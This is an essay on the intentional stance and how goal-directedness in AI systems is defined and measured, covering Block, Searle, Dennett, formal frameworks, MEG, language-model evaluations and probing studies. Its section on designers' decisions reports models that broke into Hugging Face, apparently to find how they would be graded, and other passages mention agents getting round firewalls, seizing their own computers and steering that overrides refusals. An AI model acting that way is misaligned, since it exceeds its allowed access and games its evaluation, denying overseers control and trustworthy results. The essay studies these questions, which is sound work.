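### A table of answers and a book of rules

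Two famous objections grant that a machine could behave just as an intelligent person would, but deny that this is enough. The first comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) against the idea that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. Block imagined programmers writing down every conversation that could fit into an hour, with one sensible reply stored for every possible remark. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would pass any one-hour test, but all the intelligence in its answers would be the programmers'. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

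Dennett doesn't mention Block in *True Believers*, but his discussion of *combinatorial explosion* there offers an answer to him. A small increase in what a system must deal with tends to multiply the complexity of the machinery required. If the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, a conversation of twenty turns could go in 10⁶⁰ ways, about ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth, so nobody will ever build the table. Any real machine that talks sensibly for an hour must have a more efficient way of producing its answers, and Dennett suspected that this would involve something like general principles of representation.

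This is a good reason not to worry that a real chatbot is Block's machine, but it doesn't refute Block, who only needed the table to be possible. By Dennett's criterion, the machine seems to count as a believer for as long as the stance predicts its behaviour. A person can carry on making sense after an hour, when the machine's table runs out, but this seems a poor reason to deny that the machine has beliefs. A longer table would last longer, and it is odd to think that this would bring the machine any nearer to having them. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, looks for the fault in what the machine says instead of in how it works. This objection has some merit, because a table that receives only typed words cannot tell anybody what time it is, but Block could add a clock to the input and make the table larger.

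In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with an English rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and the man matches the shapes against the rulebook and passes back answers that would satisfy a native speaker. He understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle was arguing against what he called "strong AI" (quoted in Dennett, 1987, *Fast Thinking*), the view that a computer with the right program, inputs and outputs would have a mind in exactly the sense that people do. Many readers object that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese.

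In Searle's later terms, such a machine has only *as-if* intentionality. We speak as if its states were about something, as we might say a lawn is thirsty, whereas a person's thoughts are about things in their own right. Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, asked what practical difference this would make to Cog, a humanoid robot that engineers at MIT were building. If Cog could locate a thorn in its finger, recognise it as bad and quickly pull it out, the engineers would have little reason to care that it lacked "intrinsic" intentionality, unless somebody could show that this lack would make Cog blunder about or fail to learn.

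This is an incomplete reply to Searle, because he never claimed that the missing ingredient would show up in behaviour. Realists about desire also ask for more than predictable behaviour. But the reply does separate two reasons for asking what a machine wants. One is to find out whether anything matters *to* Cog, which may well depend on what Searle was asking about. The other is to predict what an agent will do, such as whether it will find a way round a firewall, and as-if wanting is enough for that.

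### Every system has some reading

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes mathematically when an observer may treat a system as having beliefs and desires. The system can be anything that receives inputs and produces outputs step by step, possibly with some randomness. The observer imagines a world that receives the system's outputs, sends back inputs, and on some steps also produces a success signal, which the system can't see. If the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of at least one success in that world, the observer may interpret it as believing that it lives there and wanting that success. The system's real surroundings don't affect this interpretation, because a rational agent can be wrong about where it is.

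Every system can be read as pursuing some goal rationally, given some beliefs about the world. For example, if a system is taken to believe that it can never succeed, all behaviour is equally good, so whatever it does counts as rational. A stricter requirement is that the system's behaviour be the only best one given the beliefs and the goal, so that together they specify exactly what it does. McGregor and colleagues prove that the systems that meet this requirement are exactly the deterministic ones, which always respond in the same way to the same history.

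Both directions of the proof are short. A deterministic system's behaviour is the only best one in a world where the first departure from it permanently destroys any chance of success. This works even for the lectern, in a world where the slightest movement would do so. Random behaviour is never uniquely best. For example, if a machine says "heads" or "tails" with equal chances, and these lead to success with probabilities *a* and *b* respectively, it succeeds with probability (*a* + *b*)/2. This is less than the larger of *a* and *b* unless they are equal, in which case always saying "heads" would do just as well.

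An agent with a poor memory can sometimes do best by behaving randomly. McGregor and colleagues show this with a version of an old puzzle about a driver who must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether she has already passed one. If she always turns off, she takes the wrong exit, and if she never does, she misses both. If she tosses a coin at each exit, she gets home one time in four.

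Their framework also shows how hard it is to infer a system's beliefs and desires separately from its behaviour. Suppose that a system has a 90% chance of succeeding at the first step, after which action A would bring a second success. If the first step fails, the system needs action B to succeed. It can't tell which has happened. A system that wants to succeed at least once should choose B, even though it has probably already succeeded, because its choice matters only if the first step failed. An observer who thought that it wanted as many successes as possible would conclude from the same choice that it had misjudged the odds.

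These results largely confirm the triviality objection to one kind of definition. If an agent is anything whose behaviour is the best way to reach some goal, then everything is an agent, and finding such a goal tells us nothing. Dennett's own criterion survives, because he asked whether the reading helps with prediction. The imagined world in the proof has to contain the system's complete behaviour, so you can't write it down until you already know everything the system will do. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such a reading would ever be useful, and they count it as a limitation that their framework doesn't rank readings. Ranking them requires weighing how much each one predicts against how complicated it is, which is what numerical measures of goal-directedness attempt.

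One could also look inside the system. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume we know how a machine's internal state changes, and ask whether we can consistently treat each state as a belief. (A POMDP is a standard type of decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything that matters.) For this to work, each input must move the machine to a state that stands for the belief required by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The machine's output must also be the best action for its goal, given that belief.

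A counter starts at zero, goes up by one when a red light flashes and goes down by one when a blue light flashes. Suppose each flash shows the colour of a ball drawn from an urn and then replaced, and that the urn is equally likely to be two-thirds red or two-thirds blue. Every red flash should then double the odds that the urn is mostly red. We can read a count of 3 as odds of 8 to 1, and this reading stays consistent however many lights flash. If the counter jammed at 3, the reading would fail at the next red flash, which should raise the odds to 16 to 1. If the machine also bets on red whenever the count is above zero, and its supposed goal is to bet correctly, it meets the second condition too.

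This test constrains how the beliefs we ascribe to a system at one moment fit those we ascribe at the next, which Dennett's comparison of predictions does only indirectly. But it is too strict to settle what counts as an agent, because it demands exact Bayesian reasoning, which few people manage. It is also too lenient. The beliefs have to be consistent but needn't be correct, so a system could pass even if the urn it has beliefs about doesn't exist. The test might not exclude Block's table either. If a machine stores the whole conversation so far, we can always assign it whatever belief that conversation would justify, and then only the quality of its replies is left to test.

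### When nobody knows the goal

Inferring beliefs and desires from each other did little harm as long as the first guess about desires came from another source. Some researchers on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, doubt that there is such a source for a new kind of AI system. Richard Ngo, for example, argues that the stance predicts well only if we already know which goals the system is likely to have. We know this about human beings and familiar machines, but for a neural network with a trillion parameters, the likely goals are what we are trying to find out.

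Suppose a developer trains a chess program by trial and error, and in every game so far it has captured a lot of pieces and then won. One observer says it wants checkmate, and another says it wants to capture pieces and checkmate tends to follow. Like Brown and Jones, they have both predicted well. Their predictions will differ when the program reaches a position where it can force checkmate only by giving up its queen. If it keeps the queen, the first observer can still say it wanted to win and made a mistake. Because the stance allows for imperfect rationality, a failure to reach one goal can look the same as success in reaching another.

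Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe depend on what a system would do in circumstances unlike any that anyone has observed. A record of good predictions in ordinary circumstances doesn't by itself show that attributing the same beliefs and desires to the system will predict its behaviour there. Some defenders of the stance reply that one can accept an account of a system's goals only if it also holds up in unfamiliar situations. This is sensible, but to know in advance which account will hold up, one needs further evidence about how the system works inside or how training tends to shape such systems.

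The objection is strong, but the stance is still useful. Comparing the two rival readings shows the developer what to test, which a list of past moves would not. The developer can then set up the position with the queen and watch, just as an experimenter could show Fodor's peahen a big, dull tail. But the most important cases are often ones that nobody should set up for real, such as giving an AI system a chance to take control of the computers it runs on.

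### What the designers decided

A correct account of a system's goal doesn't explain how the system came to have it. In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’* (September 2026), Salvaggio complains that the AI industry now treats the intentional stance as the only explanation worth having. One of Salvaggio's examples is Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, who thinks the models that broke into Hugging Face were trying to understand how they would be graded. Coxon also warns that competition is leading companies to abandon safety procedures. Salvaggio thinks Coxon should have asked how that pressure had shaped the models instead of describing them as independent actors.

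According to Salvaggio, using the stance alone has political consequences. It moves accountability from the companies to the machine, and it encourages rules that cover the product but not the company. The popular saying that AI systems are "grown, not built" has the same effect, because it hides the designers' decisions. Salvaggio wants people to keep using the design stance as well, and to ask what the designers were trying to get the model to do.

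But Salvaggio admits to using the intentional stance often, and calls the question of what a model is trying to do "genuinely useful". Salvaggio also criticises the opposite extreme, a strict design stance in which people treat a language model as completely predictable, or dismiss its words as meaningless because nobody is speaking. Text that runs a program has effects whether or not there was any intent behind it. Salvaggio accepts that designers do not control every output, but holds them responsible for the range of possible outputs and the conditions under which the model can act, which they do control.

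These concessions bring Salvaggio close to Dennett, who never suggested that one stance should replace the others. They differ over what the design stance is for. Dennett uses it to predict a system, and it predicts a trained model badly whenever the model pursues a goal other than the one its designers selected for. Salvaggio mainly wants it to explain how the system came about and who made the relevant choices, which it can do even where its predictions fail. Coxon may be right that the models were trying to find out how they would be graded, and if so, we should expect them to look for the grading code again. But people still chose what to reward and which networks the models could reach, and responsibility for the break-in also depends on those choices.

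## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

One can measure how well the intentional stance predicts a system by comparing how probable the observed behaviour is under rival descriptions of the system.

### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two families of descriptions of a system. A *device* follows a rule that leads directly from its past inputs to its next action. An *agent* has a goal, and we predict its behaviour by working out which actions best serve that goal. Each family contains many descriptions, weighted by how plausible they were before the behaviour was observed. If the behaviour has probability *d* under the device family and *a* under the agent family, and the two families start with equal odds, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the system is an agent is *a*/(*a* + *d*).

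A falling stone is classed as a device, because Newton's laws explain why its path is a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, and can play well without searching ahead. Describing it as a device takes an enormous list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is very short, so a purely reactive mechanism may still be easiest to predict as an agent.

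Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent family had four possible goals, one for each balloon, and allowed for mistakes. A device could react only to its last move and to whatever was directly in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent family as under the device family. When it ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, its path was far more probable under the device family. The test still classified one path as an agent's even though it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

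In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. The device family explained this path better when an agent had to keep the same goal throughout, but the agent family did far better once Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional changes of goal. The result therefore depends on which agents the observer considers. An observer might say that the triangle following the walls wanted to avoid them, but the agent family did not include that goal. A triangle that moved at random was classified as a device with a probability of 0.92, even though neither family predicted its moves well, because the test only compares the two families with each other.

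Making the families as general as possible doesn't solve this. If the devices include every program a computer could run, some of them are planners with a built-in goal. The agent description can then beat the device description only by a fixed amount, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices that need a lot of computing time, which reduces the problem but gives the observer another choice to make.

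### A score in bits

A simpler rival is pure chance. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG:

MEG(π, *U*) = max over *q* of E[ Σ ( log₂ *q*(*D* | *O*) − log₂ (1/*n*) ) ]

- *U* is the utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how well it serves the proposed goal.
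- π is the system's policy, meaning the probability with which it takes each action in each situation.
- *D* is the action the system takes at one decision, *O* is what it can observe at that point, and *n* is the number of actions open to it. A random guess gives every action a probability of 1/*n*.
- *q* is a prediction based on the goal. For every level of success that a system could have at *U*, there is one such prediction, the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) It assumes nothing about the system except its goal and its degree of success.
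- Σ adds up the system's decisions, E averages over what the system actually does, and "max" selects the prediction that fits best.

Suppose a mouse comes to a fork with cheese on one side. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can smell which side it is on. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction gives its choice a probability of 1, and log₂ 1 is 0. A random guess gives its choice a probability of ½, and log₂ ½ is −1. The score is the difference between the two logarithms, 0 − (−1) = 1 bit.

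If the mouse goes to the cheese three times in four, the best prediction gives this a probability of 0.75, and the score is 0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25 + 1, or about 0.19 bits. A prediction of 0.9 would score only 0.06, because it does so badly when the mouse goes the wrong way. A mouse that finds the cheese half the time scores 0, even if it is perfectly predictable because it always turns left, wherever the cheese is.

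A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the predictions cover every level of success, including total failure. MacDermott and colleagues point out that such behaviour could be given a negative score instead. Doubling every number in the utility function doesn't change the score, because the units of utility are arbitrary. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, because a longer task gives more chances to see evidence of a goal.

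The measure cannot distinguish a system's ends from its means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect an outcome only through an intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for directedness towards that state as towards the outcome. An observer can therefore look for signs of a plan for next week in what the system does about tomorrow. But the score doesn't show whether the system would still pursue tomorrow's result if next week's no longer depended on it.

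MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small simulated world where an agent must cross a windy grid without being blown off a cliff. The more often they made the agent act at random, the closer its score fell to zero. They then enlarged the goal from one square to four, giving the agent an optimal policy each time. Its score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9 (in units of about 1.44 bits), because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. But when they searched for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its path better than the true goal did.

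This kind of search brings back the triviality objection if goals may refer to a system's own actions, because every deterministic system then gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring goals that concern something else, such as the mouse's position. They therefore see little point in scoring a language model on the text it writes. One could score an agent on what happens to the files it edits, but somebody has to choose which outcomes to examine, and the search may miss a goal that nobody thought to include. The calculation may also be impractical for large systems.

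### Willingness and ability

A mouse with a poor nose may find the cheese only three times in four even though it tries as hard as it can. MEG gives it the same score as a mouse with a keen nose that often can't be bothered. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by defining goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal. Their score is

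(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, and the model could reach 17 cm by using its full ability. If it reaches 16.5 cm, it has gained 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 1.5/2 = 0.75. A weak model that uses its full ability scores 1 and can therefore score much higher than a strong model that doesn't.

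The difficult part is finding out what the model could do. Everitt and colleagues broke each task into subtasks and tested the model on those separately. In the tower task, the blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, with a random error of typically 10% of the height each time. In the separate test, it only had to estimate the height of one block, again with unlimited measurements. Everitt and colleagues recorded the errors in its estimates, added errors of that size to the true heights in 10,000 simulated tower tasks, and picked the two blocks that then looked tallest. The average height of those towers showed what the model would achieve if it measured as carefully in the whole task as it had in the small one.

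In the second task, the model had to divide blocks whose heights it knew into two towers as close in height as possible. In the third, it also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes appeared among the messages. The fourth combined all of this with measuring the blocks. Everitt and colleagues gave the tasks to eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three, four or five blocks.

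Most models fell short of their estimated ability, especially when they had to gather information. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, but took no more and built a worse tower than it could have. GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but it did no better than other models when it also had to plan them.

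The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, the ranking was also similar in a test where a tower collapsed and the model could either rebuild it or give up. This is some evidence that the score reflects a general trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but it still performed well below its estimated ability. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse.

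The length of the text was not the main cause of the models' poorer performance on the full task, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some conditions. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, so that the text was at least as long as in the full task. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the work themselves.

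In *GDM paper*, a short commentary on the study, Thomas Kwa objected that the best models already scored close to the maximum. Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored over 95%, and even GPT-4 scored over 70%, so the tasks could hardly show whether later models were more goal-directed. This matters more now that far more capable models have replaced all eight that were tested. Kwa also pointed out that the method works only where a task divides cleanly into subtasks from which the overall result can be calculated. Most of the work people now give to AI agents, such as a day of programming, does not divide so cleanly.

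A low score also does not show that a model lacks goals. Everitt and colleagues measured how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt, but developers also train models to be brief and to finish promptly. A model that measures each block once gets the same score whether it is careless or is trading accuracy against speed, as people do.

### Reading a model's internal map

A system can also fail because it is misinformed, like somebody who walks to a bakery without knowing it has just shut. To account for this, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural tests with an attempt to read what a model's internal states represent. The study used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model that anyone can download. The model saw a maze as a grid of symbols and moved one step at a time towards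 a goal square. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from completely open to full of walls.

About 97% of the model's moves were optimal in the smallest mazes and 79% in the largest. When Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated or transposed a maze, or swapped its start and goal, they found no significant difference in performance. This suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

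The model was easier to distract with keys. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was a key but no door, it still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In a maze with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key about two thirds of the time. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the assigned goal doesn't fully predict its behaviour, though a learned association is not necessarily a second goal.

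They trained a *probe*, a small separate network that predicts what is in each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about 70% of the time, while a simpler one that could only add up weighted signals was right 39% of the time on 11 by 11 mazes. The decoded maps usually marked the agent and the goal in the right area but also in neighbouring squares, and they often missed walls. Even in the largest mazes, the probe's best guess for the agent's or goal's position was less than two squares off on average.

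Arghal and colleagues then judged the model's moves by the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the moves were optimal on that map, including 57.9% of those that were mistakes in the real maze. They conclude that many of the failures came from a poor picture of the maze and not from a lack of goal-directedness. A measure based only on behaviour would have counted those moves as evidence that the model was less goal-directed.

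This interpretation is plausible, but the figures also count against it. Some mistakes will fit the decoded map by luck, because there are only four possible moves and often two of them are optimal. The real maze accounts for about 87% of the moves, which is more than the decoded map does. Of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map, 86.6% were right in reality in the smallest mazes and 61.1% in the largest. If the decoded map contained all the information the model uses, the model could hardly be right so often when the map was wrong, so the probe must be missing some of that information. Arghal and colleagues got a closer match by considering several likely positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

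After the model reasoned in writing about its next move, the accuracy of the probe that read the map fell from 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of another probe that predicted the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The second probe could predict five moves in a row 7.3% of the time from activity before the reasoning, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the model's internal activity represents from the general layout towards the immediate choice.

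The two kinds of evidence conflict most over cause and effect. Arghal and colleagues copied the model's internal activity from one run into another where the agent or the goal was in a different place and the best move was different. If the decoded map guided the model's behaviour, this should sometimes have changed its move. Copying a single layer changed none of the 456 moves they tested. Moves did change when they copied all the layers at once, but that replaces so much of the model's activity that it reveals little about which part matters. The probes therefore show that the model's activity contains information about the maze, but not that the model acts on the particular map decoded from it.

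### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their examples is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Since the mouse can't find cheese whatever it does, all strategies are equally good, and wandering at random looks the same as an ideal search. The same is true if the grid instead contains a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

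MEG withstands this objection. If no action affects the outcome, there is only one level of success, so the only prediction left is the random one and the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MEG gives 0 in the grid without cheese but reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This would be a serious problem if the score were supposed to measure what the mouse wants. MacDermott and colleagues treat it as a measure of evidence, and watching a mouse where there is no cheese gives no evidence about how well it pursues cheese. A mouse that searched all night for absent cheese would still seem to want it very much, but to capture this, one would have to score the mouse on something it can affect, such as how much of the grid it explores.

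Rajcic and Søgaard think Everitt and colleagues' method might handle such cases better because it accounts for what a system can do. But the current formula fails if full use of the mouse's ability gives the same result as random movement, because the score is then 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

The *granularity* of goals is a harder problem. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, anything yellow, or relief from hunger. An experimenter can separate some of these by offering the mouse a yellow sponge. But one can always describe a goal more finely, and experiments can't test every difference. This is a practical difficulty too. In the windy grid, the measure gave a narrower goal a higher score than the goal for which the policy was optimal.

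The measures therefore cannot identify *the* goal of a system. They can still show how well a proposed goal predicts its behaviour, and two observers who agree on the proposed goals and on what to record will calculate the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly regard the score as a measure of the fit between a system and somebody's model of it, and accept that it can be useful if people state the model's assumptions.

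As with the intentional stance, a goal that predicts a system's behaviour well in familiar circumstances may fail to do so in new ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives mathematical bounds on what an agent will do in new surroundings, given only its past behaviour. The bounds limit how precisely anyone can predict the agent from that behaviour, even assuming that it is guided by an internal model of the world.

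Looking inside the system might help, but Rajcic and Søgaard doubt this as well. Different systems may pursue the same goal by quite different internal means. A mouse may also find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese at all. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers may have been unsuited to the job, so this is weak evidence that there was nothing to find. Arghal and colleagues had more success with a model's activity while it was working. But they decoded the location of the goal square, which the prompt had already given the model, and a model can represent where the goal is without being disposed to go there.

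Rajcic and Søgaard's last example has two mice in the same grid. Each can smell the cheese and see what the other decides, and they choose at the same time. Each mouse's choice therefore depends on the other's, which creates a cycle in the causal diagram, and MEG needs a diagram without cycles. If the mice are competing, the second also has to work out whether the first is walking away from the cheese as a bluff or because it has a poor sense of smell. Game theory has methods for such problems, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

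The circle is avoidable. If each mouse sees only the other's previous move, one can draw the moves in order with no arrow running backwards in time. An observer can also score one mouse by treating the other's habits as a fixed part of its surroundings. But the score then depends on those habits, and it could change if the other mouse adapted. This method would miss something important if several shops used pricing programs that respond to one another, because scoring each program against fixed competitors would leave out the responses that may be keeping the price high.

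## Whether language models have desires

Attributing a goal to a system may be a good way to predict its behaviour even if the system has no desire in the full sense. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write an anonymous letter that will frighten a neighbour into moving away. The chatbot answers, "I don't want to help with that", and offers to draft a polite complaint instead. Philosophers who agree on everything the chatbot does can still disagree about whether it wants the neighbour to be left in peace, because they disagree about what a desire requires.

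### Four accounts of one refusal

Interpretationists, including Dennett, think a system has whatever desires best explain its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), quote Robert Stalnaker's version, on which people desire an outcome if they are inclined to do whatever would produce it if their beliefs were correct. A single refusal is therefore not enough to show a desire. The chatbot should also refuse in Dutch, and when the user asks for the letter one sentence at a time. If it writes the letter once the user says it is for a novel, it may still have the desire, since it may believe that no neighbour will receive the letter. But if a spelling mistake in the request is enough to make it write the letter, no plausible belief explains the difference, and the desire looks doubtful.

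Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, also require an inner state that represents the outcome and plays the right part in causing behaviour. Suppose two chatbots refuse, in the same words, to help someone frighten a neighbour anonymously. One could refuse because its network represents the neighbour's fear, and the other because the words "anonymous" and "frighten" trigger a stock reply. On this view, only the first might want the neighbour left in peace, and one would have to examine the chatbots' internal workings to tell them apart.

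Timothy Schroeder proposed a different account in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). Desires usually move people to act and give them pleasure when satisfied, but Schroeder thinks neither is essential. He defines desire by its link to reward, so that to desire an outcome is to represent it in a way that contributes to a signal that drives learning. In people and other animals, dopamine carries that signal. A language model's nearest equivalent is the score in reinforcement learning, but something outside the model usually calculates the score, and the parameters normally stay fixed after training. When the chatbot refuses, the neighbour's peace doesn't contribute to any learning signal, so on this theory even a reliable refusal expresses no desire.

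The conclusion might change for a system that judged its own results and kept learning from those judgements. But the theory would then have the odd consequence that two chatbots could have identical parameters and give identical replies, yet only the one still in training would have desires. A person who lost the capacity for this kind of learning would also presumably still want food a few hours later. So reward learning may explain how creatures acquire desires better than it explains what a desire is.

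Nicholas Shea defends a fourth view, that the purpose behind the behaviour has to be the system's own. The developer trained the chatbot to turn down such requests, so the refusal serves the developer's purpose.

### Stronger evidence inside than outside

Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question into whether language models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They argue that the models meet five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation. A representation should carry information about the world, help to cause behaviour, support sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and owe its role to some process of selection.

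Researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A probe trained on the model's internal activity identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. The researchers had left every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, and the model played those games just as well, so it is hard to claim that it had merely memorised sequences. Training selects for accurate prediction of the next word or move, and keeping track of the board is a good way to predict moves, just as some grasp of physics helps to predict the text of a physics textbook.

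Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on dispositions to act weaker. They don't think the lack of a body matters much, since a person who spent their whole life typing could still want things. They also describe an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. An early ChatGPT model tended to make higher offers if it had previously played the recipient. Coding agents are more impressive, because they break a task into parts, run tests and change the plan when something fails. But their goal comes from the user's prompt, and a session typically starts without memory of earlier ones, although some products now carry notes over.

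They think instability may be the most serious problem. A slight change in wording can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to say that it was pursuing one goal by various means. One possible answer is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so the agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another is writing. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the varied behaviour. The second answer doesn't fit the refused letter, which the user plainly wanted. One could say that the chatbot really wants to please its developer, or to please users in the long run, but if we can adjust the goal after every reply, it predicts as little as the lectern's wish to stay where it is.

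Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open but expect representationalists to settle it sooner, because researchers can inspect every part of a network. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a possible test. Researchers would define the causal roles of belief, desire and intention, then count an inner state as a desire if it fills the desire role and neither of the others. According to the paper, however, they probably cannot apply this test using the tools for studying networks without evidence about behaviour.

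Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, combined the two kinds of evidence. They repeatedly let a model choose which of two tasks to complete, and calculated a score for each task from its choices. They then trained a probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal activity, to predict the scores. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the predictions correlated with the scores at about 0.87 on new tasks, and at 0.83 on topics the probe had not been trained on.

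Researchers can also use the list of weights to change the model's behaviour. Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's activity for one task and subtracted it from the activity for the other. As they went from strong negative to strong positive steering, the probability that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1% to 99%. Random changes of the same size had no effect. Steering with the weights could also override Gemma's refusal of harmful requests. In the maze study, by contrast, copying a single layer of activity changed none of the model's moves.

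So the model has an inner state that tracks what it chooses and helps to cause the choice, which is much of what a representationalist requires. But the same probe also separated true statements from false ones, which suggests that it detects something broader than desire, perhaps a general mark of approval. People can approve of a correct answer without wanting anything. A high score for a task is also very different from a representation of the neighbour living in peace.

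### Quasi-desires

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers offers a vocabulary for discussing what a model is trying to do without first settling whether it really has desires. He suggests that a chatbot can be understood as a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the desire. Interpretationists would say such a system really has the desire, but Chalmers uses the prefix to leave that open. If a chatbot quasi-desires to give the most helpful answer and quasi-believes that a certain answer is the most helpful, it will, other things being equal, give that answer.

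This is useful in everyday work. A programmer who asks whether a model thinks it is writing code for Linux or Windows wants to know which commands it will use, and does not need a theory of belief. The prefix causes trouble only if people start using it to mean that the model has no real beliefs or desires, because choosing a word does not show that.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the term "quasi-desire" covers too much. ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned people's remarks into questions, would quasi-desire to know more about them, yet the difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't feel like one of degree. But their behaviour could well differ only in degree. ELIZA did nothing to find anything out apart from asking its stock questions, so saying that it wanted to know more about people adds almost nothing to what a reader could predict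 from a short list of its rules.

Other critics say that models behave too inconsistently. Somebody who wanted to protect the neighbour would refuse the request for the letter, and would probably also notice if the user came back an hour later asking for the neighbour's work schedule. A chatbot may refuse the letter but miss the later request, or catch a subtle threat but fall for a crude trick. On this view the prefix "quasi" is harmful because it suggests a close approximation of a human desire, when the resemblance is close in some situations and absent in others. Chalmers answers that interpretation needs only a core of consistent behaviour, and that current models have one.

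He is probably right that there is such a core, but the critics are right that the term is dangerous because it doesn't indicate where the core ends. Saying that a model quasi-desires to avoid harm is informative only if one also specifies the situations in which researchers have tested this. A developer who relies on the quasi-desire in other situations is guessing.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) takes the bolder position that people's ordinary practice of ascribing beliefs and desires to language models gives some reason to accept those ascriptions, though further evidence could override that reason. The paper limits this claim to mental states that can be understood in undemanding terms. It includes desire among these but advises more caution about consciousness. Schroeder and Shea dispute that desire is so undemanding.

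### Purposes of one's own

AI agents and organisms have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, which only have effects. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, Shea (2026) holds that the purposes of AI agents and organisms are of fundamentally different kinds. Current AI agents act for purposes imposed from outside, whereas organisms have purposes of their own. The article summarises an argument Shea published in *Mind & Language*. Shea doesn't think having purposes of one's own requires biology. AI systems could come to have them, and Shea sees "tiny hints" of this already, but thinks people could also choose to go on developing AI systems as tools.

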